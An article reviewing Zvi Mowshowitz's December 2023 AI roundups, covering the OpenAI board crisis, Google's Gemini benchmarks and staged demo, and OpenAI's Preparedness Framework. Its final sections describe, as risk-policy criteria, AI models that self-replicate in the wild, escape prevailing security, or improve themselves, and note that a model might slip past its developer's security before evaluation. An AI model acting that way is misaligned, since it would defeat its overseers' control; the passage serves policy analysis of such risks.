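# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of December 2023: Gemini, OpenAI and the EU AI Act

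## The weekly posts and the aftermath of the OpenAI board crisis

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who has published a long weekly post on AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, since early 2023. He was a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering and later a trader, and he also runs Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit. The weekly posts, or roundups, are titled "AI" followed by a running number. Shortly before the four roundups of December 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired and then rehired its chief executive. That December, Google launched a rival to OpenAI's best model, negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, and the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright.

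Mowshowitz's roundups consist largely of quoted posts and articles, sometimes whole exchanges, with his comments between them. Most of the section headings recur from week to week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects things people have got chatbots to do, and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" collects the failures. "Mundane utility" is his term for the practical usefulness of present AI systems, as opposed to their long-run dangers. Later sections cover regulation, then "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", then people who are less worried. One item in *AI #41* begins with a user who tested whether ChatGPT writes longer answers when promised a tip, and found that it did, averaged over five answers per prompt. Mowshowitz then quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, who objected to promising a machine things that nobody can deliver.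 Mowshowitz comments that none of this seems likely to end well.

That roundup's table of contents has 23 entries. Mowshowitz complained at the top that he was not cutting material fast enough to keep pace with the news, and he advised readers short of time to read only the sections that interested them.

Mowshowitz gave large subjects separate posts. He published *AI #41* and "Gemini 1.0" on the same day, in the week of Google's Gemini announcement of 6 December. That week he also published "On RSPs", on the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, and "Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists", on an online movement for faster AI development. *AI #42* and "OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story" came a week later. *AI #43: Functional Discoveries* and *AI #44: Copyright Confrontation* completed the month's roundups, and "On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework" came out after OpenAI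 released that document on 18 December.

A worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future, underlies all of this. People in the field use p(doom) to mean their rough probability that advanced AI leads to such an outcome. In the month's second roundup, Mowshowitz wrote that he typically says 60% when asked, but that readers shouldn't take the exact figure seriously because his real estimate moves constantly and only the broad category matters. His estimate depends on what people choose to do. He wrote that it would be very low if humanity were determined enough not to build AI of human-level generality. If everyone published their models openly and assumed that safety was easy, it would be close to the probability that such AI is built at all. He did not think an estimate of 1% or less would hold up after a few minutes' thought.

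The posts also repeatedly discuss training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A company can estimate this number before training starts, so it is easier to write into a rule than a model's abilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz was uneasy that Google had trained Gemini across several clusters of chips at once, because that could make such training harder to supervise.

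### The firing and the argument in AI #41

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it but giving almost no details. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and the directors' duty was to its mission rather than to investors. Four of them voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to quit. Altman returned after five days. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Robison (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, and the economist Larry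 Summers joined him on the new board.

Altman's allies explained the crisis as an attempt by effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk) to stop or wreck the company. Toner denied at the time that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. Mowshowitz had been arguing since November that Altman's own conduct had caused the crisis, and in *AI #41* he found support in a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg.

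Mowshowitz did not think much of Duhigg's article, but he thought one paragraph contained the central event. Al-Sibai, citing the New York Times, writes in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that Altman had quarrelled with Toner over a paper she published that October. Duhigg reported that Altman then approached other directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, some felt that he had misrepresented them to one another as supporting her removal. An unnamed person familiar with the board's discussions said that Altman played directors off against each other by lying, and that such things had gone on for years. A person familiar with Altman's perspective said he acknowledged being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but had not tried to manipulate the board.

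Mowshowitz argued from this that a chief executive who misleads directors about each other's views in order to unseat one of them is trying to take over the body that oversees him. Directors who have good reason to believe this, and who also believe he has been lying to them for years, have a duty to remove him, and he held that OpenAI's directors had done so on those grounds. He therefore thought Duhigg had things backwards in writing that the board had decided to "go rogue", because in his view it was Altman who went rogue and attempted the coup. Even if the directors lost the power struggle afterwards, he argued, that would not put them in the wrong. He saw no evidence either way for Duhigg's suggestion that they had counted on Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, to go along.

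The reasoning holds if its premise is true, but in early December 2023 the premise rested heavily on anonymous sources, and the most damaging account came from someone familiar with the board's side. Mowshowitz called the "ham-fisted" remark a secondhand confession, which is too strong, since the same source denied the manipulation. He included "reportedly" when he wrote that Altman lied to the board for years, but dropped it a few lines later when he wrote that Altman attempted a coup. He also claimed that the law required the directors to do what they did, although a board that has caught its chief executive lying can also reprimand him or change how the company runs.

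Mowshowitz still thought that Altman leading OpenAI might turn out to be the best outcome for the world, especially with good oversight, and he was glad that Altman had blocked an earlier takeover attempt by Elon Musk. He would welcome Altman's skill at power games if Altman were on the right side when it mattered, but he could not tell whether Altman would be.

Mowshowitz found the board's silence the hardest objection to answer. He quoted John David Pressman, who agreed that deceiving directors to remove Toner would justify firing Altman, but found the vague press release and the wavering over Altman's return unacceptable. Mowshowitz conceded that he would have preferred the board to explain from the start what had happened, at least to key people. He also quoted a theory from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern that Altman had let control of the board slip when OpenAI was a very different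 company, then set out to regain it once the company had the potential to become a giant. Mowshowitz wrote that this theory, like every other, did not account for the board's refusal to explain itself.

### The leaks of December

A week later he thought the matter largely settled. In "OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story", he wrote that press leaks had confirmed many key facts in the account he had published in November, and he introduced the post to his readers with the words "The picture is clear." He restated that account in 2025, in *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*. According to him, Altman lied to directors about what other directors had said in order to force out one he disliked. Altman also misled the board on other occasions, treated employees badly, and acted irresponsibly with OpenAI's investment fund and outside opportunities. In this account, fear of AI played no part in the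 firing, except that Altman's own suspicion of safety advocates helped set him against Toner.

On 8 December the Washington Post reported (in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*) that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. They alleged that he was psychologically abusive, pitted employees against each other, and caused chaos and delays. This meant that senior leaders, as well as directors, had accused Altman. But the Post relied on two anonymous people familiar with the board's thinking, so its report was not a fully independent check on a story that had also come from the board's side. Mowshowitz says anonymous sources have since told him that his account was centrally true, but others can't assess what those sources said.

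### What the later evidence supports

Named sources and specific claims came later, and the most useful concern the attempt to remove Toner. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of her article. Hagey also reported that McCauley had said no such thing. This is much better evidence than Duhigg had, because Hagey names the speaker, the listener and the person misquoted, and McCauley would know what she said. Mowshowitz considers this lie alone sufficient grounds for dismissing Altman.

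Hagey's article also describes what the board did not know. Altman claimed that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and nobody told the directors. Altman had also taken ownership of OpenAI's investment fund without telling them, which he said was temporary and for tax reasons. Toner had made some of the same complaints publicly a year earlier. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented things to it. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* adds that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that, according to Toner, Altman repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the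 company's few formal safety processes.

These details complicate Mowshowitz's claim that the firing had nothing to do with AI safety. He is probably right that nobody on the board was trying to halt the company. Toner said so in 2023, and Sutskever's later testimony is mostly about management. But several of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews. A board that cannot find out whether those reviews took place has a kind of safety problem, even if its complaint is about honesty. Mowshowitz also had a stake in the answer, because he shares the worries of the people Altman's allies were blaming, and ordinary executive misconduct as the explanation would clear them.

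The only formal inquiry contradicted Mowshowitz's view that the directors were obliged to fire Altman, not merely entitled to. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It said the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. OpenAI pointed to this review when Toner spoke out that spring.

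OpenAI never released a report on the review, so it is hard to judge how much weight the review deserves. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to it in the New Yorker in 2026. Mowshowitz discussed their article in *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal* and concluded that the investigation had been "mostly fake". As he reads their reporting, the investigators looked only for narrow and possibly criminal wrongdoing and did not address the broader question of whether the board could believe its chief executive. Altman told the two reporters that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the review. A person with direct knowledge called that an outright lie. Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing report seems fair, but the lack of a report doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong. He also holds that either the directors had a fiduciary duty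 to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. That leaves out the possibility that they are telling the truth and were free to fire him or keep him.

Hagey also explained much of the board's silence. Much of the board's information came from Murati, who had complained to the directors about Altman's management, and they kept quiet largely to protect her. They were also counting on her support, but they asked her to take over as chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman, and she turned against them. Mowshowitz pointed out that protecting Murati does not explain why the board withheld its reasons from her, and he accepted that the board handled the firing badly. He replied to those who treat this as the whole story that Altman still runs the company, while the directors who made those mistakes have left.

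Sutskever's deposition, taken in 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is the fullest account from one of the four. Mowshowitz published extracts in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*. Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until departures from the board left Altman without a friendly majority. He confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

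The deposition also shows how much of the case came through Murati. Sutskever testified that Murati told him Altman had pitted her against Daniela Amodei, then an OpenAI executive and later a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic. According to Hagey, the screenshots behind Sutskever's dossier came largely from Murati's account on Slack, the office messaging service. So when Murati, Sutskever and the directors agree, they are partly repeating one another. But Toner says that Sutskever's account of a briefly considered merger was untrue.

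Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, gave the warmest defence of Altman that Mowshowitz quoted. He predicted that the record would show Altman to be no more flawed than anyone and more virtuous than most. Mowshowitz answered that the testimony made this hard to believe, but repeated that he would not want to swap Altman for a generic replacement. One reader took the extracts as evidence that two founders had fallen out, a common event made unusual here because the outcome was reversed and the papers became public. That reading fits Sutskever's year of waiting fairly well, but it does less to explain why Toner and McCauley, who were not OpenAI founders, voted with him.

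Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and witnesses testified under oath about the accusations against Altman. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, argued that its leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The jury also saw parts of a video deposition by McCauley, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) described as nervous and at times halting. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) takes the quotation in its title from a former director who had voted for the dismissal. Toner told the court that the dismissal resulted from a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight,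 rather than from a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He explained that he had signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, so his change of sides in 2023 did not retract the charges.

Altman contested the accusations of dishonesty. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", criticised how the board handled his removal, and said that there had been misunderstandings but that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman had lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what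 they had said but did not agree.

The court did not decide between these accounts. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* described the allegations of manipulation as largely unresolved by the verdict. Sworn testimony from several of the people involved now supports Mowshowitz's central factual claim of December 2023, that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped believing him. OpenAI's own summary of the review also supports it. The evidence that Altman deliberately deceived the directors is strong but overlapping, and he denies it. Mowshowitz's claim that the directors had no lawful alternative remains his opinion.

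### The profit cap

OpenAI's profit-making arm had a "capped profit" structure. As TechYes describes it, investors could make up to 100 times what they had put in, and profits beyond that went back to the nonprofit. In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had changed the rule so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap doubles in just under four years and reaches about 620 times the investment after ten increases. It sounded to him "like a not very capped profit". He thought that raising investors' possible share after they had already invested was normal for venture capital but very unlike a company governed by a mission. A separate clause on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) still limited profits in theory, though he doubted that anyone knew how it would work in practice.

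OpenAI's structure had been contentious from the beginning. Farrow and Marantz reported that Holden Karnofsky, a director when OpenAI created its capped-profit company, objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against the deal, but the minutes list an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

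OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it converted the capped company into a public benefit corporation, an ordinary for-profit form with a stated public purpose. It had also planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but gave up that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now owns 26% of the business, and all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board. Mowshowitz calls the conversion the second-largest theft in human history because, he argues, investors received all the profits above the cap and gave nothing in exchange. OpenAI describes the foundation as one of the best-resourced in the world, and argued at the trial that nobody had promised to keep the company a nonprofit forever.

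How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how likely returns of more than 100 times the investment were. Such returns would come mainly if AI took over a large part of the economy, which is the scenario the cap was meant for. The annual increases in the cap that Mowshowitz objected to were due to start in 2025, the year OpenAI abolished it.

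## Google's Gemini launch: the benchmark scores and the staged video

On 6 December 2023, two weeks after Altman's return ended the board crisis at OpenAI, Google announced Gemini 1.0, its rival to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model came in three sizes. Gemini Nano, small enough to run on a phone, went into the Pixel 8 Pro that day, and a version of Gemini Pro began powering Bard, Google's chatbot. Google held back Gemini Ultra, the largest, until early 2024. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023), the heads of Google and its AI lab DeepMind, explained that safety checks and further tuning were still under way. They also wrote that Ultra beat the best published results on 30 of 32 common benchmarks.

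Mowshowitz published *Gemini 1.0* the next day. Only Pro was available to the public, and he judged it clearly behind GPT-4. He thought Gemini had a rather short context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but its low error rates in speech recognition impressed him. He focused mostly on Ultra, which outsiders could judge only by the numbers and videos that Google chose to release.

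### The MMLU score

The best-known score was Ultra's on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gave Ultra's score as 90.04%. The benchmark's creators had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, and the previous best score by a model was GPT-4's 86.4%. Mowshowitz joked that a score just above 90% was "not suspicious at all".

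Google got that score by having Ultra write 32 chains of thought for each question, each a piece of written reasoning that ends in an answer. If enough of the 32 answers agreed to meet a threshold, Google took the most common one. Otherwise, it used the answer Ultra gave directly, without any reasoning. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using a part of the benchmark reserved for tuning.

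*Gemini* breaks the result down in an appendix. Its main table also includes results from the standard test, in which the prompt contains five sample questions with their answers.

| How the model answers | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five sample questions in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% |
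| 32 chains of thought, or the direct answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

On the standard test, Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points. That may overstate the gap, because it relies on OpenAI's published figure, and the two models were almost level on direct answers in Google's own comparison. Ultra leads that comparison only in the last row. Written reasoning alone raised its score by one point and GPT-4's by three. Falling back on the direct answer then added five points for Ultra and nothing for GPT-4. The fallback can help that much only if Ultra's 32 attempts tended to disagree on the questions where reasoning gave wrong answers, and if its direct answers to those questions were often right. Google did not explain why this was true of its model and not of GPT-4.

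Mowshowitz noticed the catch immediately, and raised the possibility that GPT-4 could reach 89% with inventive prompting, which would leave very little between the two models. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) called the presentation misleading because Google had compared Ultra's score using its own best method with GPT-4's standard score. The technical report does include GPT-4's score with Google's method, 87.3%, which is still lower than Ultra's. But the text of the launch announcement mentioned only a "new benchmark approach", and left out that Ultra scored lower than GPT-4 without it. The method also had little to do with using the product. Mowshowitz wanted a setting that would let a paying user switch it on.

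### "4.03 GPTs"

To get past the single headline number, Mowshowitz averaged the scores in Google's table over the benchmarks for which it included GPT-3.5. There are eight of them, covering mathematics, coding, reading and common sense as well as MMLU. GPT-3.5 averaged 61, GPT-4 79.05 and Ultra 80.1. If the 18.05 points between the two OpenAI models count as half a GPT, Ultra's place on the scale is

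4 + 0.5 × (80.1 − 79.05) / (79.05 − 61) = 4 + 0.5 × 1.05 / 18.05 ≈ 4.03.

Mowshowitz meant this partly as a joke, but it holds up reasonably well, because the two models remain nearly tied when the doubtful scores are replaced or removed. His averages use the MMLU scores from Google's special method. With the standard scores, Ultra gets 4.01. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Ultra 87.8%. Google found that a little extra training on certain web pages lifted Ultra to 96%, which Mowshowitz took as a strong hint that GPT-4 had seen such pages in training. Without HellaSwag, Ultra gets 4.06.

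He then raised his estimate to 4.1, reasoning that gains are worth more near the top of a scale and assuming that Google had not picked the benchmarks for their results. A score of 4.1 would require a lead of about 3.6 points instead of one. The assumption is doubtful, since Google chose the benchmarks. Mowshowitz quoted the investor Joey Krug, who thought Google had fudged the comparison across the board, and Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who found the MMLU comparison somewhat unfair but thought the coding gain was real. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, Ultra scored 74.4% against 67.0% for GPT-4, but the GPT-4 figure was an older one from OpenAI. On a new set of coding problems that Google had kept off the web, with GPT-4 tested in November 2023, the lead shrank to one point. Mowshowitz still expected GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newer version, to be the best model for practical work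 with text.

### The staged video

Google also released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI" ("multimodal" means able to handle images and sound as well as text). TechCrunch reported that it had a million views within about a day. It shows a person drawing, performing tricks and playing games while a synthetic voice comments on the action. Gemini appears to recognise a duck as the person draws it, and to follow a paper ball hidden under shuffled cups. The video looked like a live conversation with a machine that was watching through a camera.

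The team behind the video gave Gemini still images and typed text; there was no live conversation. Google's creative director, Alexander Chen, described the prompts in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which Google also published on launch day. When shown a photograph of a fist, Gemini answered that a person was knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when it received all three hand positions together with the hint that this was a game. For the cups, the team first typed out two example swaps, giving the ball's position after each, and then asked Gemini to complete a third. Chen wrote that Gemini sometimes got this wrong when both of the swapped cups were empty.

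The planet question shows the effect of the editing most clearly. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that in the film the tester shows pictures of the sun, Saturn and Earth and asks only whether the order is right. The order is right by mass but wrong by distance from the sun, and the typed prompt told Gemini to consider distance. The film therefore made it look as if Gemini had worked out which order the tester meant without being told.

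When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked about the film, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the team had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Google had disclosed some of the editing. The film's opening caption mentioned "a series of images", according to Pixel Envy's *Google’s Tricky Gemini Demo*, and the YouTube description said that Google had cut the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. The description didn't mention that the spoken questions differed from the typed ones. Some Google employees complained internally that the film made such results look too easy to get, according to press reports cited by The Decoder.

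Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied on X that all the prompts and outputs were real, "shortened for brevity". He said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like, and that Google had made it to inspire developers. He also posted a recording of himself getting similar answers from images and text. On 11 December Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, told a conference that the video was "completely real" (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The answers do seem to have come from the model, but Hsiao also said that all the prompts were real, which is hard to accept because the video left out the part of the planets question that made it answerable.

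Mowshowitz got this wrong at first. He replaced the original passage, and only traces of its wording survive in the comments. One reader asked what he meant by saying the demo wasn't faked, then concluded that Mowshowitz had seen the accusations but doubted them because he saw no reason for Google to do that. When the reader described the still images and typed prompts, Mowshowitz replied that this would be "more fake than I realized". He put a correction notice at the top of the post and now answered the question of whether Google had faked the video with "Yes. Just yes. Shame on Google on several levels."

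The notice was prominent and the new verdict was blunt, but Mowshowitz overwrote the old verdict, so readers can't easily see how large the mistake was. Chen's account had been public since the day before Mowshowitz posted. The current post even includes a remark from someone who found it instructive to compare the video with the actual prompts, and Mowshowitz himself warns that viewers should be more sceptical when production value is higher. His reaction to the content needed less revision, since he wrote that the video had mostly bored him even when he assumed it was real, because he already expected AI to be able to do these things.

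Google later unlisted the video, according to an update to Bouchard's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (2023). In 2024, Google let visitors to its developer conference try the ability staged in the video with Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could understand "conversational speech prompts and live video feeds at the same time", according to Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*.

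### Honesty as a sign of safety

In *Gemini 1.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that he treats DeepMind's honesty in reporting capabilities as an important sign of its commitment to safety, and that he saw "worrying signs" of a willingness to twist Gemini's results. The safety precautions themselves neither worried nor reassured him much.

Mowshowitz did not spell out his reasoning, but it is easy to supply. Outsiders depend on a company's own tests to learn what an unreleased model can do, and a company that distorts its results to look impressive might also distort them to look safe. The weakness in this argument is that the dangerous error would be to understate a model's abilities, whereas Google overstated Ultra's. Anyone who believed Google's claims would have asked for more caution. The launch is evidence about safety testing only if dishonesty in advertising carries over to it, and different people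 may do that testing under different pressures.

Google's conduct that week was also mixed. It reported a HellaSwag score below GPT-4's, although it had just shown how to get a higher one that beat GPT-4, and it dropped another benchmark because the test data might have leaked into the training data. It published the real prompts on the same day as the video. It also held back Ultra, its strongest model. Mowshowitz called this the biggest safety precaution of all, because Google could first learn from a huge public trial of the harmless Pro. He added that Google wasn't even calling this a safety precaution. That isn't quite right, since Pichai and Hassabis had said that Ultra was waiting for safety checks, though they did not describe Pro as a trial run for it.

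Like Google, Meta has presented a model in a way that flattered it in comparisons. In 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters (Willison, 2025). If competitors facing the same pressure behave in the same way, inflated scores are better evidence of that pressure than of differences between companies on safety. Mowshowitz's sign seems worth watching, but it is a weak one judging by this launch.

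### Was progress getting harder?

His second inference was that the whole field increasingly seemed to face "some sort of natural barrier" near the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a chess-style rating. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #42* that many models had come close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had got past it. A week later, in *AI #43*, Gemini Pro joined the cluster, which lay between 1105 and 1116 points. These models were practically equal, since an 11-point difference means that the higher-rated model would win about 51.6% of votes.

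In *AI #42*, Mowshowitz concluded that progress might be getting more difficult under the current paradigm, partly because Google, with all its resources, had only matched a model that OpenAI had released nine months before, and OpenAI had not substantially improved on it. On launch day, David Manheim, a policy researcher, had called Gemini slight evidence that progress was not accelerating as many had predicted. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, had asked whether they were close to a plateau. Mowshowitz made fun of Marcus for arguing that Gemini was bad for OpenAI both by being so good and by not being good enough, but a week later his own view on the plateau was similar to Marcus's.

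Even then, there were reasons to doubt that Gemini's scores were evidence of a barrier. Google had built Pro as a lighter, cheaper model, and Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* had described it on launch day as Google's answer to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #43* that Pro's score was what he had expected. Pro's score is poor evidence of a barrier if it was roughly what Google was aiming for. The same applies to Ultra if, as Mowshowitz assumed in *AI #42*, Google set out to beat GPT-4's scores as quickly as possible and announced the model once it had. *AI #42* also included an Arena result that counts against his view, in which GPT-4 Turbo had improved on the previous GPT-4 by more than that version had improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hassabis also told Platformer that there was "a lot more juice left to get from scaling", although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

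The argument also depends on how much computing power Google used. Mowshowitz cited an estimate of 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Ultra, with wide error bars, and hinted that it was no coincidence this fell just below the US reporting threshold. The research group Epoch AI now estimates 5.0 × 10^25 for Ultra and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, both with low precision. If the older figure for Ultra is right, Google used more than four times GPT-4's compute to match it, which would be a discouraging result. The newer figure lowers the ratio to about 2.4 and puts Ultra too far below the threshold for the hint to be very convincing.

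Google released Ultra in February 2024, in a paid service called Gemini Advanced, and renamed Bard as Gemini. The first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a year later, in February 2025. Part of the apparent barrier in December 2023 may therefore have been that nobody had yet trained a much larger model. Mowshowitz had hedged with the words "under the current paradigm", and a defender could point out that much of the later progress came from training models to reason at length before they answer. Still, his inference was a poor guide to what came next. The cluster at GPT-3.5 level was temporary, and models far stronger than GPT-4 followed.

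Google went from matching its rivals to competing for first place. On 28 October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, first in its overall index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Google released Gemini 4 Neon three weeks later. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

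## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring catastrophic risks from its models and deciding when to stop. It labelled this first version a beta. Anthropic already had a similar document, its responsible scaling policy (RSP), which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. Mowshowitz had discussed such policies in "On RSPs" earlier that month, and he reviewed OpenAI's framework on 21 December.

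### The rules in the beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. It has four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each is rated low, medium, high or critical. The rules apply according to a model's highest rating in any category, so a model that is low in persuasion but high in cybersecurity counts as high.

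OpenAI planned to score each model with and without its safeguards. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would use the most dangerous version they could make, including copies trained for the misuse being tested. The post-mitigation score would account for safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests or limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation risk was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The company would repeat the tests throughout training, including whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled.

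In the autonomy category, a model is rated high if it can carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards AI improving itself. OpenAI's example is a change to OpenAI's code that trains a new model to be better at editing code. A model is rated critical if it can survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit with minimal human instruction, escape despite prevailing security, or do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency.

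If a model in training reaches high autonomy, OpenAI must tighten security against theft and cannot release the model until safeguards bring its score down to medium. OpenAI may still train the model and use it in-house, because the beta framework defines deployment as release for "external impact". If the model reaches critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, safeguards must bring the risk down to high before development continues. OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model won't start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to.

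The Preparedness team runs the tests and reports every month. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides and can do so without the group. The board receives the reports and can reverse the decision. After the board crisis, Mowshowitz welcomed this power because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive.

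### The reviews

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz wrote that the framework had exceeded his expectations. He was very happy that it existed and that OpenAI was open to revising it. He also liked the name, having objected to "responsible scaling policy" as inaccurate. He preferred OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling of effective compute to Anthropic's commitment to test only at every fourfold increase. But he thought Anthropic put more emphasis on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Anthropic had also designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it, whereas OpenAI relied on forecasts.

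Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, was also positive in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He found the document much clearer than Anthropic's and thought there was about an 80% chance that policymakers and other non-experts would agree. He especially liked the promise of yearly safety drills, though he wanted OpenAI to hold them at least five times a year.

Mowshowitz mainly objected that several of the critical thresholds were too high. He called each of the three critical abilities in autonomy a five-alarm fire. He pointed out that a model that can get past prevailing security can also get past OpenAI's, and may already have done so by the time anyone scores it. He would have halted development at high autonomy, at least until safety research had advanced. Wasil also worried about high autonomy, because OpenAI could use such a model internally, and it might speed up AI research enough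 to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement. He wanted either a lower threshold or specific procedures to prevent this.

Mowshowitz also thought the gap between high and critical looked too small. In the CBRN category, a model scores high if it enables someone who has taken an introductory university course to create a threat, and critical if it enables anyone to create a known threat. He guessed that with GPT-4's help, a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of such a course in six months. If the levels are that close, a company that waits for a high score may have little time before a model reaches critical.

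So it matters when the company stops. Mowshowitz read the rule as allowing OpenAI to build a critical model and then halt. He wanted it to halt as soon as further training might plausibly produce a critical ability, regardless of safeguards, because nobody knows that training itself is safe. His reading was a little harsh, since the rule also covers forecasts. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, the company suspends work on a model it expects to become critical within six months. But it resumes once safeguards are ready, and the underlying model then becomes critical anyway. Mowshowitz objected to this: "You do not get to count your mitigations anymore".

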